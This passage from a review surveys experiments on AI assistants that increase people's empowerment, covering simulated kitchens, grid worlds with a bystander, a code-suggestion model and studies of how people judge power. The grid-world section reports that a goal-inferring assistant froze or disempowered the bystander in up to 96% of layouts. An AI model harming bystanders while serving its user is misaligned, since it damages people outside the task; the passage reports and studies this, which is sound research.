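The new method did best in every kitchen. But the method that inferred rewards did no better than a random assistant in two of them and hardly better in the third, so beating it is little evidence that the new method would beat goal inference done well. In one recorded game, the new assistant waited until the other player put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. Following the player's lead increases the effect of their actions, but it may not be the quickest way to make the soup.

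Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated player.

### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using small grids with an assistant, the user it was helping and a bystander. The user and the bystander were simple programs that each planned a path to a goal and received a new one on arrival. The assistant learned either to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three moves or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

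They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability. The table shows how often the bystander lost out.

| What the assistant can do | It increases the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

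By the paper's definition, any loss counts, however small. If the researchers applied it without a threshold, roughly half the layouts would count as losses even if the assistant had no systematic effect on the bystander. The figures near 50% are therefore hard to interpret, while 27% and 96% are more informative.

In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. This counts as a loss compared with an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander.

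Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant already allowed for those movements because it calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moved at random. If this is right, the large difference in the last row comes partly from how each assistant modelled the bystander, not only from its objective.

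They also tried an assistant that increased the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham's measure for a group can sometimes favour a different action than a simple sum of each person's power. Suppose the assistant can raise the user's power from 2 bits to 4, but only by lowering the bystander's from 1 bit to 0. The sum rises from 3 to 4, but with ξ = 1 the group measure falls from about 0.4 to −0.1. An assistant that maximised the sum would therefore go ahead, while one that followed the group measure would not. Their locked-door experiment had only one person, so it did not test this part of the measure either.

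### Writing code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong about what they wanted. So the researchers trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

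The Empower method needs only a collection of programs that people have written. It cuts a program off at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each following piece of text was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

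In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. In a separate test, one language model played the programmer and another assisted it with difficult coding problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with ordinary training on examples, or nearly three times as high.

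Ellis and colleagues have taken this approach closer to everyday use than the other experiments have, but their human model only predicts what programmers will write. If programmers usually forget to check for an empty list, the omission is predictable, so the assistant will learn to leave out the check as well. But an unusual typing error would look like an important decision because it is unpredictable. Christiano's objection to judging models by their predictions applies here too. The method works where the predictable text is mostly what people want, which is probably true of routine code.

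### Goal inference in a larger world

Goal inference has also improved since 2020. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) had an assistant infer goals in a building game, and they also tested it with people. The game has vastly more possible goals than the grid, so the failures in the grid look like a weakness of Du and colleagues' particular method.

A building game would be an awkward test for an assistant that only widened people's options. It could usefully fetch materials and clear the ground. But a finished wall rules out many other buildings, so the assistant might have little reason to build one unless walls were easy to remove. None of the experiments above tested such an assistant on the same building tasks, and their direct comparisons of the two routes use only small grids and simulated kitchens.

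### How people judge power

These experiments ask whether an assistant helps, but not whether its measure matches what people mean by power. Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, looked at this in three experiments, in which people judged which of two players had more power in 30 economic games. The researchers compared three explanations of the judgements:

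- the difference in the resources each player could expect to receive
- the difference in how much each player controlled the other's resources
- the difference in the number of options each player could choose from

A combination of the first and the third explained the judgements best. This supports Heitzig and Potham's decision to base a measure on options, but suggests that options are only part of what people mean by power. Suppose Ana can choose one of eight different $1 vouchers, while Ben has no choice and receives $100. If each outcome is a possible goal, Ana has 3 bits of power and Ben has 0. Many people would probably hesitate to call Ana more powerful.

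A designer could bring the measure closer to these judgements by giving more weight to more valuable goals. The software would then need information about what people value, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid relying on. The change may not be worthwhile, because Okoroafor and colleagues studied how people recognise power, and an assistant might do better to increase something else.

The judgements were also comparisons between two players, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure does not compare people's power with the AI system's. In their example with the boxes of switches, the people's power increases by this measure, but someone asked which side had more power would probably choose the robot, which ends up with more of the switches.
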